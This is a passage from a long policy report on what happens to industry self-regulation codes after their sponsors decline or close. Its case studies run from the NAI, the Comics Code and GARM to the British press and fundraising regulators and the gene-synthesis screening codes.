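Somebody updated the alliance's site again after 2008, and there were signs of another update in 2011, when the FTC and Congress had returned to online privacy. The site then listed about thirty members, fewer than half the original number, and at least one of them, Cendant, no longer existed. The alliance was not accepting new members, but visitors could still read its 1998 guidelines.

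The alliance had become dormant, but this was easy to miss from its website. The membership page had no date, so a visitor could not tell whether the companies listed were still committed to the guidelines or had just never asked to be removed.

### The decline and revival of the Network Advertising Initiative

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), announced at an FTC workshop in 1999, was a code for companies that place ads on other companies' websites and track people from site to site. The pressure grew the following year, when DoubleClick, one of the largest such companies, retreated from a plan to merge people's names with anonymous records of their browsing. Parker (2000) reported in *Groups React to DoubleClick Change of Plans* that DoubleClick blamed a lack of government and industry standards, and that industry groups said they were moving urgently to write some. The NAI issued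 its own 21-page standards in 2000, with the FTC's support.

Under the standards, people could refuse targeted advertising through an opt-out cookie, a small file in their browser that signaled their choice to the companies. But clearing their cookies could also delete the opt-out. Gellman and Dixon add that the opt-out often failed to work and that companies adopted newer tracking methods that the code did not cover. A code like this needs regular revision, and the NAI did not update its standards until 2008.

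The NAI began with twelve members, only a fraction of the industry, and fell to two. Gellman and Dixon date this low to 2002 in one place and 2003 in another. They quote an earlier World Privacy Forum report that the NAI had only two members for two years, so both dates may be right. The NAI then created a class of associate members who did not have to comply fully with its standards. Membership grew, but by 2006 associates outnumbered regular members. A membership list from that year would have made the code look stronger than it was. The NAI later abolished the category.

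The Network Advertising Initiative's (NAI) standards required audits of members, but Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that any took place, and the NAI never published any information about them. The NAI had delegated enforcement to TRUSTe, which ran a privacy seal for websites. TRUSTe published less and less about complaints against NAI members, and in 2006 it stopped reporting on them separately. TRUSTe was also a member of the NAI for one year, which weakened its independence.

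A separate monitor is not enough to protect a code when its sponsoring body declines. TRUSTe outlasted the NAI's worst years, but public reporting on the NAI's complaints still stopped. A monitor also needs money and a duty to continue specific tasks, especially when the sponsoring body has only two members left to check its work.

The FTC's renewed interest revived the NAI. When the FTC scheduled a public meeting on online advertising in 2007, several companies joined the NAI or said they would. In 2008 the NAI published new draft principles and gave the public 45 days to comment, which it had not done with its original principles. Membership then increased.

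A few years later, the NAI's director, Marc Groman, described a much more active body in AdExchanger's *Think Do Not Track Is Defined?*. It had about 95 members. Before a company could join, staff sent it a questionnaire, read its privacy policy and marketing materials, and made sure its opt-out worked. Every member then had a compulsory annual review, and the NAI published reports on compliance. Groman said every member had had to change something to get in, and at least two companies had dropped a line of business in the previous year because it conflicted with the code.

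Groman had an obvious interest in praising the programme, but he had also been the FTC's chief privacy officer and knew what a regulator would look for. If his account is accurate, the revived NAI was doing the checks that its predecessor had promised. But in 2011 the World Privacy Forum estimated, from a chart it called illustrative, that the NAI represented only about a third of the online advertising business. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a broader body that also covered advertisers and internet providers, had also taken over the lead on self-regulation.

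Gellman and Dixon thought nobody could fairly judge the new NAI until the pressure for better privacy rules had faded again. That is a sensible test, but Groman's interview came too early to meet it. Regulators were still paying attention, and a web standards group was discussing a "Do Not Track" browser setting that could have restricted his members' business.

The NAI was probably easier to revive because it had never closed. It still had a name, a text and some members, so companies that suddenly wanted a code in 2007 could join it. The IRSG had none of these by the 2005 hearings. But the NAI's later recovery did little for the people advertisers had tracked during its decline.

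### Falling pressure and the lack of a plan

The World Privacy Forum argues that these bodies all disappeared because new appointees to the FTC showed little interest in regulation or legislation. The dates give this some support. Between September 2001 and the end of 2002, the IRSG closed, the Privacy Leadership Initiative handed over its work, the Online Privacy Alliance went quiet, and the NAI fell to two members. The NAI's recovery is stronger evidence, because companies rejoined when the FTC's interest returned.

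There are other possible causes. Many internet companies failed or merged after the stock market crash of 2000, so some of the NAI's members may have left because they were in trouble or no longer existed. Online advertising had also recovered by 2007, which would have given the NAI more companies to recruit. The IRSG could cite a new law. BBBOnline kept its programme open for about five years after the others declined, which is hard to explain if companies supported codes only when the FTC was watching. Belonging to an established organisation with other work may have helped BBBOnline continue.

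The FTC praised the IRSG early on, but by 2000 it had concluded that self-regulatory privacy programmes fell "well short" of the protections it wanted. But it had little power to write general privacy rules itself, and Congress did not have to follow its recommendations. Gellman and Dixon think this left the FTC little choice but to look favourably on industry codes. In 2010 its staff still listed "robust, enforceable self-regulation" as one possible way to let people refuse online tracking.

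Gellman and Dixon also found that the industry bodies typically had too little money and "no long-term plan for survival or transition". Members could usually leave at any time. The Privacy Leadership Initiative was a partial exception, since it had a large advertising budget and arranged a handover. But none of the five histories mentions a fund to keep audits going, or an arrangement for somebody else to hear complaints if the body closed. Such plans would have been easiest to make at the start, when the companies most wanted to impress the FTC.

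One of Gellman and Dixon's remedies is a rule that companies should commit publicly to a code for a set number of years and promise to fund it throughout. This would prevent a chain of exits during the term, as long as the companies stayed solvent and somebody was willing to enforce the promise. The NAI would have needed a long term. If its twelve founders had signed up for five years in 2000, their commitments would have expired in 2005, two years before the FTC took an interest again.

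## Codes that stayed in use after enforcement stopped

When the Online Privacy Alliance went dormant, its guidelines and an undated list of members stayed on its website. Two American comic book publishers kept printing the industry code's seal of approval on their covers after the reviews behind the seal had apparently stopped. In online advertising, companies still sort content using the categories of an alliance that closed in 2024.

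### How wholesalers enforced the Comics Code

The Comics Magazine Association of America, a trade association of publishers, adopted the Comics Code in October 1954, a few months after a US Senate subcommittee held hearings on comics and juvenile delinquency. According to Nyberg, a communication scholar who has written a history of the code, its 41 provisions stressed respect for parents and government besides covering crime and horror, and the reviewers also removed slang. Publishers had to submit each comic before publication, and only comics that passed could carry the seal.

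The association could not stop a publisher from selling an unapproved comic, but the wholesalers who supplied the shops handled only comics that had the seal, with two exceptions. William Gaines, who published horror comics, at first refused to join the association but gave in because he could not get his comics distributed. He resigned in October 1955, closed his comics business and started *Mad* magazine, which the code did not cover.

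Even a large publisher could not ignore the association for long. Around 1970 Marvel asked the association to approve a Spider-Man story about drug abuse. The association refused, but Marvel published the story anyway. At a special meeting in February 1971, the other publishers reprimanded Marvel, and its representative promised that it would publish nothing else without the seal. Marvel's request also led to a looser code, which took effect the same day.

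This arrangement weakened when specialist distributors began to supply comic shops directly. They would carry comics without the seal, so a publisher that failed a review, or never asked for one, could still reach customers. Even members of the association set up separate imprints for these shops and skipped the review. The reviewers kept working, but their refusals mattered less and less, and most of the code's enforcement was gone long before the reviews ended.

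In 1989 the association revised the code again, after DC called the 1971 version an embarrassment and considered dropping the seal. The new code had two parts, a set of general principles and a list of specific rules for editors. Nyberg reports that the association forbade releasing this document to the public. Parents who saw the seal on a comic in the 1990s therefore could not look up the rules it had met. Marvel left in 2001 and set up its own age ratings, after the reviewers refused to approve a violent issue of *X-Force*.

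### The seal after the reviews stopped

The association had very little money by then. Bleeding Cool's *The Comics Code's Last Executive Director* (2011) cites tax returns for 2006 to 2008 that showed annual income of about $38,000 and expenses of about $44,000. Kellen, a company that runs trade associations for a fee, managed the association until 2009. Kellen received no fee in 2010 but kept the association's bank account open and filed its tax returns, so the association still existed on paper.

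The association also depended on a few people. Its last executive director, Holly Munter Koenig, credited Paul Levitz, the president of DC, with keeping it together after its founders had died. Levitz stepped down from DC in 2009. Michael Silberkleit, Archie's chairman and another officer of the association, had died in 2008. Bleeding Cool concluded that the code faded because a new generation had taken over the publishers.

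In January 2011 DC announced that it was dropping the seal, and reporters began to ask who had been reviewing the comics. Newsarama, a comics news site, found no evidence that the association had functioned since 2009. Archie still printed the seal, but its president, Mike Pellerito, told Newsarama that the company hadn't submitted anything "for a year or more", according to The Signal Watch's *Death of The Comics Code Part 4* (2011).

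DC gave a different account. A spokesperson said the company had paid its dues and submitted comics through December 2010, according to Comics Beat's *So now who owns the Comics Code's historical archives?*. Newsarama asked how and to whom DC had submitted them but had received no answer when it published its article. DC may have been sending comics to an office where nobody read them, or someone may have looked at them informally. No one has produced an approval from that period.

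| Publisher | Stopped submitting comics | Stopped printing the seal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvel | 2001 | 2001 | Its own age ratings |
| Bongo | Not known | April 2010 | An "All Ages" label |
| DC | December 2010, by its own account | January 2011 | Its own age ratings |
| Archie | January 2010 or earlier | February 2011 | None announced |

If review did end in 2009, DC put the seal on unreviewed comics for between one and two years, and Archie did so for at least a year. The practice may have lasted longer. Joe Field, a comics retailer, thought that for some years any company that had paid its dues could use the seal, because he had seen it on comics that would never have passed a review.

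Part of the explanation may be that publishers printed the seal themselves. An anonymous Comics Beat reader, who claimed to have sent comics in for review, said they mailed photocopies and then printed the seal unless the association objected, which it rarely did. The comment is hard to verify, but if it is accurate, the association's silence counted as approval, and a publisher would have noticed little difference when the reviewers left. If each comic had needed a signed certificate, the system would have visibly failed the first time nobody signed.

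Customers apparently didn't notice either. Bongo, the publisher of the *Simpsons* comics, replaced the seal in April 2010 without announcing it, and nine months later journalists were still listing Bongo as a user of the code, according to Bleeding Cool (2011). The seal had lost most of its value as a signal, so displaying it with no enforcement behind it could do only limited harm. The harm would have been more serious on a product that people bought because of the seal, such as food for someone with an allergy.

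### What publishers did without the code

Starting with its April 2011 titles, DC replaced the seal with age ratings that it assigns to its own comics. According to the press release reprinted in GoCollect's *DC Comics replaces Comics Code with rating system*, the "Everyone" rating allows cartoon violence and "Teen" allows mild violence and suggestive themes. The original code had required every approved comic to suit the youngest readers. Ratings let a publisher sell any of this material if it is labeled, so DC gave up that requirement as well as the outside review.

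Archie said that it would change nothing. According to Comics Beat's *Archie drops the Code*, Pellerito told reporters that the code had never affected Archie's editing as it had other companies', and that the publisher had to answer to its fans. We have only the company's word for this, but it is plausible because Archie sold comics for all ages, and its readers and their parents would have objected to anything else. Archie's practice could continue without the code because the code had required little that Archie would not have done anyway.

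This makes Archie weak evidence that codes have lasting effects on companies. Better evidence would come from a publisher that disliked a rule, obeyed it while the reviewers were working, and kept obeying it afterwards. Instead, once comic shops would take unapproved comics, new publishers produced work for adults, and the association's own members created imprints to do the same.

Nobody seems to have compared the contents of comics before and after 2009, and the association's records may be hard to get access to. The writer Sean Howe looked for its files in 2010 but could not find them. A former representative told him that the association had no legal duty to keep its old documents and that many had been in Silberkleit's office. Koenig later said that the records had been in storage and were on their way to DC's lawyers. A historian who wanted to know what the last reviewers had approved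 would need permission from DC, one of the companies they reviewed.

In September 2011, the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund announced that the association had assigned it the rights to the seal (CBLDF, 2011). The fund defends the free speech of people who make and sell comics, so it opposed the kind of control that the seal had stood for. According to a later CBLDF account, the fund's director, Charles Brownstein, said that the association had approached the fund while winding down and donated the seal, although some reports described a purchase. The fund uses the seal for education and fundraising.

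A closing body can give its old mark to an organisation that does not want to certify anything. The seal now has an owner that could object if a publisher used it to claim approval, whereas nobody objected in 2010. Having such an owner is useful because companies may go on citing a programme after it closes, as some did when they kept referring customers to BBBOnline's defunct privacy programme.

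### GARM's categories without GARM

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) closed more abruptly. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade association, set it up in 2019 after a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. GARM worked on brand safety, which means keeping a company's advertisements away from content that could damage its reputation. Its members included advertisers and the agencies that buy advertising for them.

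GARM's main text had two parts. The Brand Safety Floor described content that no advertiser should support, in categories such as online piracy and spam. The Brand Suitability Framework used the same categories but sorted milder content into low, medium and high risk, and each advertiser decided how much risk to accept. According to the FTC's *Dentsu Complaint* (2026), an antitrust complaint against three advertising agencies, a group of agencies called the Advertiser Protection Bureau published the first version in 2018. GARM released its own version in 2020 and added misinformation as a category in June 2022.

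In July 2024, a committee of the US House of Representatives accused GARM of probable antitrust violations. On 6 August, the social network X sued GARM and several advertisers, alleging that they had illegally withheld billions of dollars in advertising. Three days later, WFA's *Statement on the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM)* (2024) announced that GARM would stop its activities because the allegations had drained its resources. Old GARM posts on the WFA's website carry a notice that GARM has been discontinued, whereas the Online Privacy Alliance's site gave visitors no such notice.

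Four days after GARM closed, GroupM, an agency owned by the advertising company WPP, told business partners it would keep following GARM's standards. In December, *Retooling Brand Safety in a Post-GARM World* (Meier, 2024) reported that Pinterest said the floor and the framework "remain in place" there. YouTube's head of sales in the UK and Ireland said YouTube had not changed any of its policies. Vanessa Otero, who runs the media-rating company Ad Fontes Media, told Meier that companies kept using GARM's categories even if they no longer said so publicly.

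According to Otero, many of the advertising companies in GARM seem to have kept the working parts of their code but stopped talking about it, because publicly promising to follow GARM's standards had become a legal and political risk. The comics publishers did nearly the reverse, displaying a seal while nobody checked their work.

The categories were still in advertising software in May 2026, 21 months after the closure. Google's *Brand safety targeting*, a help page for advertisers, listed a filter from the company Scope3 that uses the GARM framework to screen out unsuitable websites and apps. DPG Media's *Brand Suitability Controls* says advertisers can avoid twelve categories of content at low or medium risk on the publisher's own sites. It says that GARM's framework also has a high-risk level, but that none of DPG Media's content falls into it.

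These pages show that the tools are available, but not that advertisers use them. DPG Media's tool excludes only what an advertiser chooses to exclude. A help page can also go out of date, but a filter that customers can still select is better evidence than an old list of members.

The categories probably lasted because keeping them was cheaper than replacing them. GARM's closure removed the cost of running it (F in the participation condition), so a company could keep the categories as long as they were of any use to it. Changing them would have meant rewriting software and agreeing on new terms with every business partner. Otero noted that there were no competing sets of categories to switch to. Advertisers also still wanted the service. In a survey that Meier cites, taken days after the closure, 60% of advertisers and agencies called brand safety and suitability a major concern when buying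 advertising through automated systems.

The survival of the categories doesn't show that companies will keep a costly promise, because a shared vocabulary is useful to a company even if it ignores the advice that comes with it. For example, an advertiser can agree that a video counts as high risk and still buy an advertisement next to it.

### Whether advertisers still avoid the same content

The WFA credited GARM with reducing the share of advertisements that supported harmful or illegal content from 6.1% in 2020 to 1.7% in 2023. The WFA had an obvious interest in that figure, and its statement does not compare GARM's members with other advertisers. Platforms might have removed more harmful content in those years without GARM. Still, the share was a regular measurement of the outcome GARM cared about, and the WFA's statement does not name anyone who would continue measuring it.

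Compliance was already patchy when GARM closed. Forrester's *The Curtain Falls On GARM* reported that researchers found many WFA members advertising on content below the floor. The researchers announced this the day after X filed its lawsuit, when GARM was still operating. The advertisers had used brand-safety technology from companies affiliated with GARM. Some may not have known where their advertisements were appearing, because software buys much online advertising in a fraction of a second.

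GARM's checking had a different weakness from the Comics Code's. Outside companies such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science sell tools that measure where advertisements run, so the checking did not need GARM's staff or money and could continue after the closure. But the tools had let through content that the floor prohibited. They are also commercial products, and the companies that sell them cannot discipline an advertiser that ignores the results.

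After the US presidential election in November 2024, several large companies, including Disney, IBM and Comcast, reportedly started advertising on X again. They may have relaxed their standards after GARM closed, but they may instead have feared a lawsuit or political retaliation, or decided that X's own controls were good enough. X claimed that its platform was 99% "brand safe" and cited measurements by DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science. A company can return to X and still use filters to avoid particular posts.

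To find out whether GARM's closure changed advertisers' behaviour, a researcher would need the share of members' spending that went to content below the floor before and after August 2024, and ideally the same figures for advertisers that had never joined. Without these figures, the categories' effect on spending is mostly unknown, although their continued use is well documented.

The categories also need revision, and it isn't clear who will do it. An anonymous industry source told Meier that new problems would keep arising and the tools would have to change. Otero thought the existing categories were already too broad for news. She expected the tools to improve because customers wanted more precise ones, but said the lawsuit had discouraged new industry initiatives. Individual software companies can update their own products, but "high risk" may then come to mean something different in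 each.

One attempt at a successor made little headway. The 614 Group, a research and consulting firm, led a research project that was publicly described, according to the FTC's complaint, as an effort to continue GARM's work. The agency Dentsu joined the project but withdrew after further scrutiny from the House committee. In October 2024, an executive at a major trade association wrote that the associations had agreed to wait until after the election before deciding what to do next.

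### The FTC's orders against the agencies

These events came to light because the FTC took up the case after GARM had closed. It first restricted brand-safety agreements in a September 2025 order that allowed the agency Omnicom to buy its rival IPG. On 15 April 2026, the FTC and eight states filed their complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. They alleged that the six largest agencies, which handled 52% of US media billings, had agreed on a common brand-safety floor instead of competing. They also alleged that the categories for misinformation and disputed social issues had cost conservative publishers advertising revenue.

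The three agencies settled on the day of the complaint without admitting liability, so no court has tested the allegations at trial. The law firm Proskauer describes their orders as materially identical. The FTC filed its *Complaint* (2026) against Havas, the last of the six, on 30 June. Havas agreed to similar terms, and the court has since approved that order too.

The FTC treated the standards' survival as a reason to act. In its complaint, it cited GroupM's memo and the trade association executive's email as signs that the agencies could resume their agreement if the political situation changed. It also said that the Advertiser Protection Bureau, which wrote the original floor, still meets. The bureau's parent association said in February 2026 that brand safety was not a current priority but might become one again if advertisers wanted it.

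The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) prohibits WPP from agreeing with rival agencies to limit business with publishers because of their news or political content. WPP also may not direct clients' advertising using lists based on political viewpoint, including judgments that something is misinformation. A client can still ask for such a list, but WPP may not offer that list to anyone else.

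The order treats GARM's categories unequally. It explicitly leaves out fraudulent content, and nothing in it seems to stop WPP from steering clients away from piracy or spam on its own initiative. But WPP can now apply the misinformation category only when an individual client chooses to use it. Since all six agencies are under similar orders, they could not safely meet to write a new shared definition of misinformation.

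WPP must also accept a monitor for five years, half the order's ten-year term. WPP employs the monitor but needs the consent of FTC staff to dismiss them for anything short of serious misconduct. Each year, WPP must tell the FTC how many times each publisher appears on lists that clients requested on political grounds. WPP has no comparable duty to report on the rest of the floor, so the FTC will learn more about how clients use the category it objected to than about whether they still avoid piracy or spam.

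## Codes taken over by another private body

Advertisers and platforms could keep using GARM's categories because nobody had to run them. Audits and complaint handling need an organisation, so they continue only if another body takes them on. The handover can fail if the new body doesn't get everything it needs from the old one and from the signatories.

### What a transfer requires

Suppose the self-storage council had looked for a successor before it closed, and a mediation charity had agreed to run the Storage Code. The charity would need the right to publish and change the text. The council could sign over the copyright and the name if it owned them, but not if they belonged to an outside drafter. The new owner must also want to run the code, which the fund that received the Comics Code's seal did not.

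The forty companies would also have to agree, because they had promised to accept the council's decisions, not the charity's. In English law, an organisation can usually pass on its rights under a contract, but it needs the other party's consent to pass on its obligations. The simplest solution is for each company to sign a new contract with the charity. This lets the charity add terms, such as fines, but it also gives every company a convenient opportunity to leave. The council could have avoided the need for new contracts by having companies agree at the start to accept any successor it named, though some might have refused to sign anything so open-ended.

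The charity needs start-up money even if every company signs. If running the code costs $20,000 a month and companies take three months to pay their first invoices, the charity needs $60,000 before it receives anything. The council could hand over its reserves, if it has any and its constitution does not require it to return them to members.

Suppose eleven customers are waiting for decisions when the council closes. The two bodies have to agree who will decide those cases and under which procedure. They might divide cases by the date of the complaint, so the charity would hear a complaint made next month about an auction held last year. But then companies must agree to let the charity judge conduct from before they signed with it. If the bodies divide cases by the date of the auction, the council has to stay open until the last complaint about an earlier auction arrives, which may be impossible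 if it has run out of money.

The council's two employees know which companies cut corners, and their files record recurring problems. The charity could hire the employees, but the files contain customers' personal details and companies' contracts, so the council may need permission to hand them over. The public also has to know where to complain, so companies must update the links on their booking pages. This is easy to forget, as Equifax's outdated references to BBBOnline showed.

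### The Editors' Code under a new press regulator

The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) handled complaints against British newspapers and magazines under the Editors' Code of Practice. It had no legal powers, and publishers paid for it through an annual levy. In 2011 a phone-hacking scandal at the newspaper publisher News International led to the Leveson Inquiry into press ethics, which condemned the PCC.

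The PCC helped to plan its own replacement. In January 2012 its new chairman, Lord Hunt, proposed a regulator with powers to investigate and fine newspapers. The PCC then announced that it would transfer its "assets, liabilities and staff" to a transition body, according to iMediaEthics' *UK Press Complaints Commission Is Closing*. Including the liabilities is important because if a successor takes only the assets, people with claims against the old body may have nobody to pay them. International Business Times' *The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) has confirmed its imminent closure* reported unanimous agreement in principle to move to a new regulator, which did not yet have a name or a starting date.

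The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) opened on 8 September 2014, the day the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) closed. The PCC had kept working until then. Evans (2015), in *Media and Law Review of the Year 2014*, cites Hacked Off, a group that campaigns for tighter press regulation, which found a 9% rise in complaints that the PCC resolved after a newspaper admitted breaking the code and offered redress. Newspapers may have been behaving worse or settling more readily, but either way the PCC was still handling complaints.

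IPSO opened with the same version of the Editors' Code that the PCC had used, according to 5RB's *IPSO launches*, so it did not have to write any rules first. A separate group of editors and lay members, the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, reviews the code and publishes a handbook to it, so the code still had a maintainer when the complaints body was replaced.

Although the text of the code stayed the same, IPSO's decisions could differ from the PCC's. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *Introducing IPSO* said that the PCC's precedents did not bind IPSO, although IPSO could choose to use them. The PCC's website stayed up for a time as a record of its rulings from 1996 to 2014, according to Access to Law's *Press Complaints Commission*, so editors could still look up how the PCC had interpreted a clause.

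IPSO also had a wider remit than the PCC and, in particular, committed to monitoring newspapers and enforcing the code. A body that only answers complaints will miss breaches that nobody reports, so monitoring could make the same rules considerably stricter in practice.

Publishers had to sign up to the new body. Gribbon names the Express, Mirror, Mail and Telegraph groups among those that did, along with *The Sun*, *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*. IPSO regulates the large majority of the industry, but not all of it. A smaller regulator, Impress, is officially approved as meeting Leveson's recommendations, but IPSO has refused to apply for approval.

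Critics complained that too little had changed. A letter to a newspaper on the eve of the launch said that IPSO had the PCC's premises, many of its staff and its flawed complaints system. Hacked Off called IPSO a "sham regulator". Evans reports that Sir Alan Moses, IPSO's chairman, conceded that it did not comply with Leveson's recommendations but insisted it would be independent.

A smooth transfer requires some of the things the critics disliked. CIPR, the professional body for public relations in the UK, asked for both continuity during the changeover and a system that rebuilt public trust. Keeping the old body's staff and premises helps continuity, but it makes trust harder to rebuild when the public distrusts that body.

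The unchanged code is weaker evidence for the critics than it may seem. According to CIPR, the PCC lost public confidence mainly because some titles would not submit to self-regulation, and because people doubted that it deterred misconduct. Rewriting the code would not have solved either problem. A better test of IPSO is whether its monitoring finds breaches the PCC would have missed, and whether publishers change their behaviour as a result.

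### How the fundraising code changed hands

Three private bodies regulated charity fundraising in the UK before 2016. The Institute of Fundraising, a professional body, had developed the Code of Fundraising Practice over about twenty years. The Fundraising Standards Board (FRSB) handled complaints, and the Public Fundraising Regulatory Association (PFRA) kept the rule books for street and door-to-door fundraising.

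In September 2015, after public criticism of charities' fundraising, a cross-party review led by Sir Stuart Etherington recommended replacing this system. The government accepted the whole review eleven days after it was published, according to UK Fundraising's *Cabinet Office accepts all recommendations of Etherington review of fundraising self-regulation*. The FRSB would close, and a new regulator funded by charities would take over the institute's code.

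The institute for fundraisers, which had been writing the rules for fundraisers, could have kept publishing the code after the FRSB closed. Control of the code instead passed to the new Fundraising Regulator. The regulator gave the job of writing the rules to its own Standards Committee, whose chair it named in March 2016, as Civil Society's *Fundraising Regulator announces chair of Standards Committee and final two board members* (2016) reported. Civil Society's *Fundraising Regulator to launch at the beginning of July* (2016) reported that the regulator also planned to take over complaints and look for problems on its own initiative.

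The handover took place on 7 July 2016. UK Fundraising's *New Fundraising Regulator takes over from today* (2016) reported that the regulator began accepting complaints that day, with a full procedure on its website, and took responsibility for the code and the PFRA's rule books. Donors had somewhere to take complaints throughout the roughly ten months between the review and the handover.

The funding was less settled when the regulator opened. It was still consulting on how to raise money, and proposed that most of it should come from a stepped levy on charities, according to Farrer & Co's *New Fundraising Regulator goes live and consults on fees*. The levy therefore can't have paid for setting the regulator up. A stepped levy makes a chain of exits less likely than equal fees would, but the regulator still had to collect it. Two years later it was still putting its energies into this, according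 to Withers' *The Fundraising Regulator reaches its second birthday* (2018), which put the word "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the levy.

When the FRSB closed, it returned unspent fees to its 1,800 members. It also planned to give a surplus of about £20,000 to the Small Charities Coalition, according to Civil Society's *FRSB closes and will donate surplus to Small Charities Coalition* (2016). Returning the fees was fair to charities that had paid for a service they would no longer receive, but the new regulator could not count on that money during its first months, before its own levy was in place.

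The transfer did not cover the whole of the UK, because the Scottish government and the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations chose not to take part in the new regulator. The council and Scotland's charity regulator opened a separate complaints line on the same day, according to Civil Society's *Fundraising Regulator officially launches*. Scottish donors could still complain, but a charity that raised money on both sides of the border now had to deal with two complaints systems.

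The new owner soon began to revise the code and made six changes after a consultation. The Institute of Fundraising welcomed them, according to Civil Society's *Regulator makes six key changes to the Code of Fundraising Practice*. The institute's policy manager said that many of its members already considered these practices normal. If so, the changes mostly affected charities that did not already follow them. The regulator has kept the code up to date since then, and the latest version took effect on 1 November 2025, after charities had been given six months to prepare, according to the Fundraising Regulator's *New fundraising code published*.

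### Two screening codes for synthetic DNA

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, mostly for research. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of the smallpox genome and had it sent to a house in London. Many companies checked orders for dangerous sequences only some of the time or not at all.

That summer, seven companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis. They worked with the FBI on a procedure for reporting suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Five German companies outside the consortium founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in 2007 and began drafting a screening code.

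Under the IASB's code, software compares each order with GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences. A human expert reviews worrying matches, and the company investigates the customer before it fills the order. This screening was expensive. Maurer (2017), in *The New Self-Governance*, says that a biologist with a PhD might need up to two hours for an order, and the average order cost only $10,000. In 2009 two large companies outside the IASB, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper check without human experts. Critics said it was less effective than what many companies already did, and its backers had withdrawn it by September.

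The IASB finalised its code that November. Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that the IASB's five members had pledged to adopt the code but that other companies would not commit. John Mulligan of Blue Heron, one of those companies, thought firms might sign different documents but "it's going to come to the same thing". About two weeks later, Blue Heron, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and two other companies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with its own screening protocol. The protocol also required human review, and Maurer, who had helped to formulate the IASB's code, considered the two texts almost indistinguishable in substance.

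The IASB remained active for a while. Two large Chinese companies said within weeks that they would comply with its code, and the association planned a group of experts to advise its members. Staehler (2013), a former IASB board member, presented the association's work at a German Ethics Council hearing in April 2013. According to his slides, codes covered at least 13 companies with more than 90% of the world's production, but this figure does not show how many had signed the IASB's code. He described the IGSC's code as nearly the same as the IASB's, but called the IGSC closed and the IASB open.

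By 2024 the IGSC's protocol had apparently replaced the IASB's code as the industry's usual reference, without a formal transfer. In 2014 *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* named both codes as the basis of the industry's self-regulation. Ten years later *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* pointed readers to the IGSC's protocol and US government guidance for the industry's voluntary practices. It is unclear whether the IASB dissolved or went dormant, or what its signatories did about their pledges.

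A company could move easily from the 2009 IASB code to the IGSC's, because both required almost the same work. The danger was that a company would stay with the IASB code, which nobody revised, and miss the IGSC's later changes. In 2017 the IGSC required yearly updates to its database of dangerous sequences, and in 2020 it recommended screening mixtures of short DNA strands as well as genes. Its 2024 version requires members to keep their screening results for at least eight years and forbids sales of DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers unless the resellers identify the final users.

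Maurer is more critical of the IGSC's founders. He says that American companies lobbied the US government, which published weak draft guidelines in late November 2009. Executives then argued that their companies already did more than the government wanted, and talks about further private standards essentially stopped. His source is Markus Fischer, the chief architect of the IASB's code, so this is one side's account of a dispute. Maurer also says the guidelines relied entirely on computers, but Epstein and colleagues describe a draft that told companies to follow up with customers when an order raised concerns. Still, the IGSC did not issue the second version of its code until 2017, which fits Maurer's claim that work stalled for a time.

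The IGSC is more plausibly a successor to the inactive 2006 consortium than to the IASB. Blue Heron, GeneArt and Integrated DNA Technologies helped found both the consortium and the IGSC. In ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, an executive of Integrated DNA Technologies said that more than three years of collaboration had included close consultation with the FBI. The relationship would therefore have begun at about the same time as the consortium. The companies seem to have maintained it while the consortium went dormant, and then brought it to the IGSC.

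The IGSC has also become more open, and so has taken up part of what had set the IASB apart. It now has 36 member companies with about 80% of the global market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Small companies, non-profits and academic institutions can join without a vote, and anyone may follow the protocol. The IASB had also written its code for academic and public institutions, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *IASB Welcomes New Recommendations of the U.S. Government for Biosecurity*.

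### Solvency, timing and stricter rules

| Code | What was separate beforehand | Gap | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' Code | A committee that reviewed the text | None | Same text at first, with more monitoring |
| Fundraising code | The text, which a professional institute owned | None for complaints, but the levy was not settled | Revised, with the regulator looking for problems itself |
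| IASB screening code | A rival group with nearly the same rules | None for companies that switched to the IGSC | Stricter in the IGSC's later versions |

Both British handovers avoided a gap because the old body kept working until the new one was ready, which took money and staff after everyone knew it would close. The PCC and the FRSB could do this because, although they had lost public confidence, their members were still paying. A body that closes because its members have left, or because a lawsuit has drained its resources, as happened to GARM, will find it much harder to keep working until a successor is ready.

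Separate ownership of the text made the British transfers simpler but probably wasn't the main reason for them. A public inquiry had condemned the PCC, and the government had backed a plan to replace the FRSB, so publishers and charities had reason to fear something worse if they did nothing. The same pressure may explain why neither successor began with looser rules.

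## Codes taken into law, licences or official rules

The Editors' Code and the fundraising code survived because publishers and charities accepted a new private regulator. A state can also keep a code in force itself. Companies must then follow the code whether or not any association wants to run it, and the industry loses some or all of its control over the text.

### Four methods and who can amend the text

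After the Storage Code's council closes, the legislature could tell a regulator to adopt the code as an official rule. Every storage company, including those that never signed the code, would then have to give sixty days' notice of a rent increase, and the regulator would decide on any amendments. Later corrections on the retired committee member's website would have no legal effect if the rule adopts the code as it stood on a particular date, but they could change the law if the rule adopts the code "as amended from time to time".

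Terry describes how New South Wales used its fair-trading law in 2007 to make a voluntary national code compulsory for all vehicle repairers and insurers in the state. Elsewhere in Australia, the code bound only the companies that had signed it.

Under registration, an association writes the code, and a regulator puts it on an official register and can then enforce it. The association proposes amendments, and the regulator decides whether to register them. If the association closes, the regulator can still enforce the registered text, but somebody else has to propose any changes. ASIC's approval of financial codes has traditionally been weaker. Terry notes that breaking an approved code did not in itself break the law and led only to the consequences set out in the code, so approval alone could not make up for the loss of the body that enforced it.

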